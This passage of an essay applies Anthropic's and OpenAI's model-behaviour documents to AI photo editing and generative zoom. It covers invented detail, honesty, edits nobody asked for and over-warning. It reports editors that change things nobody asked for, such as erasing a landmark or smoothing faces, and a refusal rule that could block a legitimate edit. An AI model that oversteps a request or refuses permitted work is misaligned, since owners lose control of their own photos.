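Anthropic also lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can still ask. By the same reasoning, a camera mode called "Illustration" could add any amount of invented detail without misleading users. Huawei's Moon Mode gave users a slight indication that the camera might do this, but an ordinary zoom slider gives none.

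Claude must also not try to create false impressions through other means, such as "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". This is stricter than World Press Photo's rules, which let a photographer crop out a bystander. Anthropic defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood". The Slashdot commenter who was delighted to see everyone's eyes open would presumably consent to that illusion, but hardly anyone would consent to being misled about a number plate. By this definition, the same processing can be acceptable in one picture and deceptive in another.

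These honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. Anthropic treats whether Claude should help someone deceive a third person as a question of avoiding harm. Under that division, software that erases the partner does not deceive the woman who asked for the edit, and the remaining question is whether the edit harms her relatives or her former partner.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For a camera, that would include being truthful about having generated the letters on a sign.

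*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model may help people reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as a choice they have already made. Google's automatic version of Best Take comes close to doing that, since the owner doesn't choose the faces. The owner does choose to switch the feature on, but before any of the pictures exist.

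The previous edition (OpenAI, 2025), which Mowshowitz considers similar to the new one in philosophy and practice, includes examples that apply well to zoom. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't quite make out the label and ask for the name. It breaks the rules if it identifies the pill as ibuprofen or flatly refuses to answer. A camera that sharpens an unreadable number plate into definite letters does the equivalent of identifying the pill as ibuprofen.

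Another example is MD5, which, like SHA-256, is a formula that turns any text into a short code. The model may give the MD5 code for "hello" from memory because that code appears all over the web. For "gremlin", it should recommend software that can calculate the code, since a guess would almost certainly be wrong. The familiar face of the moon is like the code for "hello", while a number plate is like the code for "gremlin" because a million other plates reveal almost nothing about it.

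OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. A chatbot can hedge by writing "I think it says 608", but blur is one of the few ways a picture can show uncertainty, and training for realism removes it. Generative zoom therefore tends to produce either the best or the worst kind of answer, and viewers can't tell which they are seeing.

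Both companies describe these documents as aims that their models don't always meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe 2026) presents a set of tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec. The web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says the company wrote it for its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A zoom model is highly specialised and has no conversation in which it could flag uncertain details. The honesty rules also focus on the user, but a photo may mislead someone who never used the software, such as a grandchild.

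### Changes nobody asked for

Editing software may change more than the photo's owner requested. Before their study of personal photos, three members of Wu and colleagues' team tried several editors, including Photoshop and tools from Google and OpenAI, on four stock pictures. They chose Flux.1 Kontext partly because it consistently followed requests for precise local changes, but in the study it sometimes removed things that participants wanted to keep, such as the landmark that disappeared along with a crowd. Newer editors may do better.

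Unrequested changes to faces can be harder to notice. Wu and colleagues cite practitioners' analyses of AI photo restoration, which suggest that even minimal "enhancements" can make facial features more alike. One would expect this from a prior, because a typical nose is a good guess when an old print leaves the nose's shape uncertain. One such guess may do a portrait little harm, but a family that restored a whole album this way could lose the resemblances between generations.

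Unrequested changes to a photo have a partly technical cause. An eraser that works only inside a selected area can leave every pixel outside it unchanged. Editing tools that take typed requests often regenerate the entire picture, using the original as a guide, so anything in it may change.

OpenAI offered a useful rule for its chatbots. If a request makes an action logically necessary, the model should tell the user what it will do but needn't wait for approval. If an action goes beyond what the request clearly implies, the model should ask first. In photo editing, removing a crowd requires adding some pavement to fill the gap, but it doesn't require removing a landmark. When Johnson extended a photo with Apple's tool, the tool had to continue the side table but didn't have to add a potted plant. The man whom Apple's reframing tool generated from a scrap of hat is a harder case, since something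 had to fill that space, but a soft blur would have filled it without inventing a face.

A phone could catch many of these changes by comparing the picture before and after the edit. It could then restore the original pixels outside the area the request concerned and highlight any other changes before the owner saves the result. The comparison would have to tolerate slight shifts in colour and position, or it would highlight everything. Some owners won't mind such side effects, and Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec lets users override the rule on controlling them, which it previously did not. Telling the software to do whatever it likes with the background in effect overrides that rule, but asking it to remove a crowd does not.

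### Four questions about an altered picture

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Norms for photos need to work when the answers conflict. The two documents and the photo cases suggest four candidates.

Software should be more cautious about changes it makes unasked than about changes the owner requests. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude, noting that a financial adviser who moves a client's money unasked is more to blame than one who follows the client's instructions. Software should also guess less when somebody is likely to act on the result. This adapts OpenAI's advice to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does.

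Owners and manufacturers should consider the people in the picture and those who will see it. Anthropic compares Claude to a builder who gives clients what they want but follows the safety codes that protect others. Owners and manufacturers should also keep an unaltered version, because harm is less serious when people can reverse it.

| | Did the owner ask for it? | Will anyone rely on it? | Whom else does it affect? | Does the original survive? |
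|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon shot | Only by pressing the shutter | Rarely, apart from buyers judging the zoom | Hardly anyone | Yes on recent Pixels with generative zoom |
| Swapped face | Yes if by hand, less clearly if automatic | Perhaps, to judge how people got on | The person whose face it is | If the phone keeps the exposures |
| Erased stranger | Yes | Rarely | The stranger, who may be glad | If the owner keeps it |
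| Zoomed number plate | Only by pressing the shutter | Quite possibly | The owner of another car | Yes on recent Pixels with generative zoom |

A ban on all unrequested changes would stop phones from adding craters to photos of the moon, but it would also stop them from reducing noise. A more reasonable rule would allow unrequested detail where the prior is very reliable or where nobody will act on the result. A moon photo taken as a keepsake meets both conditions. It is a poor guide to what the zoom can do, but manufacturers could fix that by showing buyers an unenhanced picture from the same lens.

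Asking whether the owner requested the change distinguishes a face swapped by hand from one swapped automatically, but not a real smile from a generated one, because the owner can request either. The question about other people does distinguish the two smiles, because only a generated one can show a reaction Dev never had. A fair norm would let owners choose among expressions people really had, but expect them to ask those people before generating new ones. Friends would usually agree at once. Phones couldn't enforce this norm, so following it would be mainly up to owners, though an app could help by offering the unaltered frame to everyone in a shared album.

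None of the four questions gives much reason to object to erasing a stranger. The software can't tell a stranger from a former partner, so the owner is mostly responsible for that difference. A manufacturer can still make sure the original survives, but sending it with the edited picture would be a mistake. A grandchild might be grateful for it, but someone who had erased a violent former partner would not. A better default is to keep the original with the owner and attach a note to the edited picture saying that somebody was removed.

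The number plate gives the strongest reasons for restraint, and a little arithmetic shows how strict the standard should be. Let p be the chance that the model reads the whole plate correctly, B the benefit of a correct reading and C the harm of a wrong one, and count a blurred plate as zero. On average, sharpening the plate does more good than harm only if

pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

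If a wrong plate does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability p that the plate is correct must be above 90%. A model that gets each character right 95% of the time will get all seven characters right only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷), if its errors are independent. It would need about 98.5% accuracy per character to reach 90% for the whole plate. For the texture of a lawn, a wrong guess does almost no harm (C is close to zero), so even a poor guess is acceptable.

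Google already excludes people from generative zoom, and could also exclude lettering that the burst doesn't resolve. But a strict version of this rule might have kept the zoom from making the metal sign in Delhi legible for Bhutani. Saving both the plain and generated versions avoids that problem, as long as people know to check the plain one before they act on what they read.

### Paternalism and too many warnings

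One objection is that these norms are paternalistic. A father who erases a stranger from his own beach photo doesn't need the phone's manufacturer to judge the edit. OpenAI made most of its rules easy for users to override, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

Most of the norms, however, limit what software does without a request, so they give the owner more control. A camera that automatically merges faces leaves its owner fewer decisions than one that lets the owner choose which version to keep. If the owner might regret an edit, the app could mention this once and then make the edit. The previous Model Spec recommends a similar approach when a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals.

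The objection is stronger against refusals. Apple's rule against erasing the main subject may stop some people from deleting a partner out of spite, but it could also stop a woman from removing a violent former husband from her favourite picture of herself. Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, and wants Claude to respect people's decisions about their own affairs even when it voices concern. A picture of two people isn't entirely one person's affair, but the software has too little information about them to decide the matter by refusing.

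Another objection is that people will stop reading the warnings. Suppose a generative model has altered 400 of someone's photos, and four of them contain an error that matters. If the phone warns about all 400, only one warning in 100 is useful. If it warns only about unresolved lettering, altered faces, and people added or removed, it might give 20 warnings that include three of the four errors, so about one in seven would be useful. These numbers are invented, but they show why fewer warnings can inform people better, even though one error goes unannounced.

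The phone can record other, minor changes in the photo's credential without interrupting the owner, and anyone curious can look them up there. OpenAI advises its models to make an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question. A camera could likewise show the merged group photo with a button that restores the original frame.

Selective warnings would still miss some invented details. The false pattern Bhutani found in a window involved no letters, faces or people, so the phone would have given no warning. An owner used to the warnings might even have trusted the pattern more because there was no warning.
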